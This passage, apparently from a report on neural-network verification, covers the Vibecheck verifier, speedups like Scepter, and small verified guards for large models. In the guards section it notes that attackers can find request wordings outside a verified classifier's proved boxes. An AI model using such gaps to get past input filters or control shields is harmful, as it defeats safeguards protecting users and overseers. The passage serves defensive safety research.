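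Most of Vibecheck's methods were already known, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and optimized slopes. Its developers describe only its GPU-based branch and bound as "maybe new". The competition suited an AI programmer because the benchmarks were public before the deadline, so the agent could test each change against them. Vibecheck approached the limits on network size and difficulty but didn't extend them, and it left two of the three hardest VGG16 queries unsolved. In software verification, by contrast, AI has proved properties of far more code than people ever had.

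Better engineering can still make some verification problems much faster to solve. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes Scepter, which generates bound-computing code tailored to each network instead of repeating the same preparation for every piece of the input domain. Scepter solved all 80 quadrotor-stability queries within 19 seconds, while the same splitting procedure with the library auto_LiRPA solved only 12 within 25 seconds. But the network has just 275 parameters. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that uses up to 96 percent fewer cases on some queries. Gains of this size help most with queries slightly beyond what current verifiers can solve, and frontier models are much further beyond it.

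### Small networks that guard large ones

Developers can already get some benefits of frontier-scale verification by verifying a small network that guards a large one. The proposers of safeNLP suggest using verified classifiers to screen requests before they reach a larger model. If the classifier provably blocks a request, it doesn't matter how the larger model would have answered. But the proof covers only boxes around known examples, and an attacker can look for wordings that fall outside those boxes.

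Guards work better for physical actions. If a large model steered a drone, a shield like the one described by Zhu and colleagues could override any command that would take the drone outside the set of states proved safe. A small neural certificate like those in the cersyve benchmark could mark the safe states, and current verifiers can handle networks of that size. The guarantee would still depend on an accurate model of the drone.

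A guard of this kind can be small because its requirement involves only a few physical quantities. But a guard that recognizes dangerous advice would have to understand biology, chemistry and the intentions behind a conversation about as well as the model it guards, so it would probably be about as large and as hard to verify.
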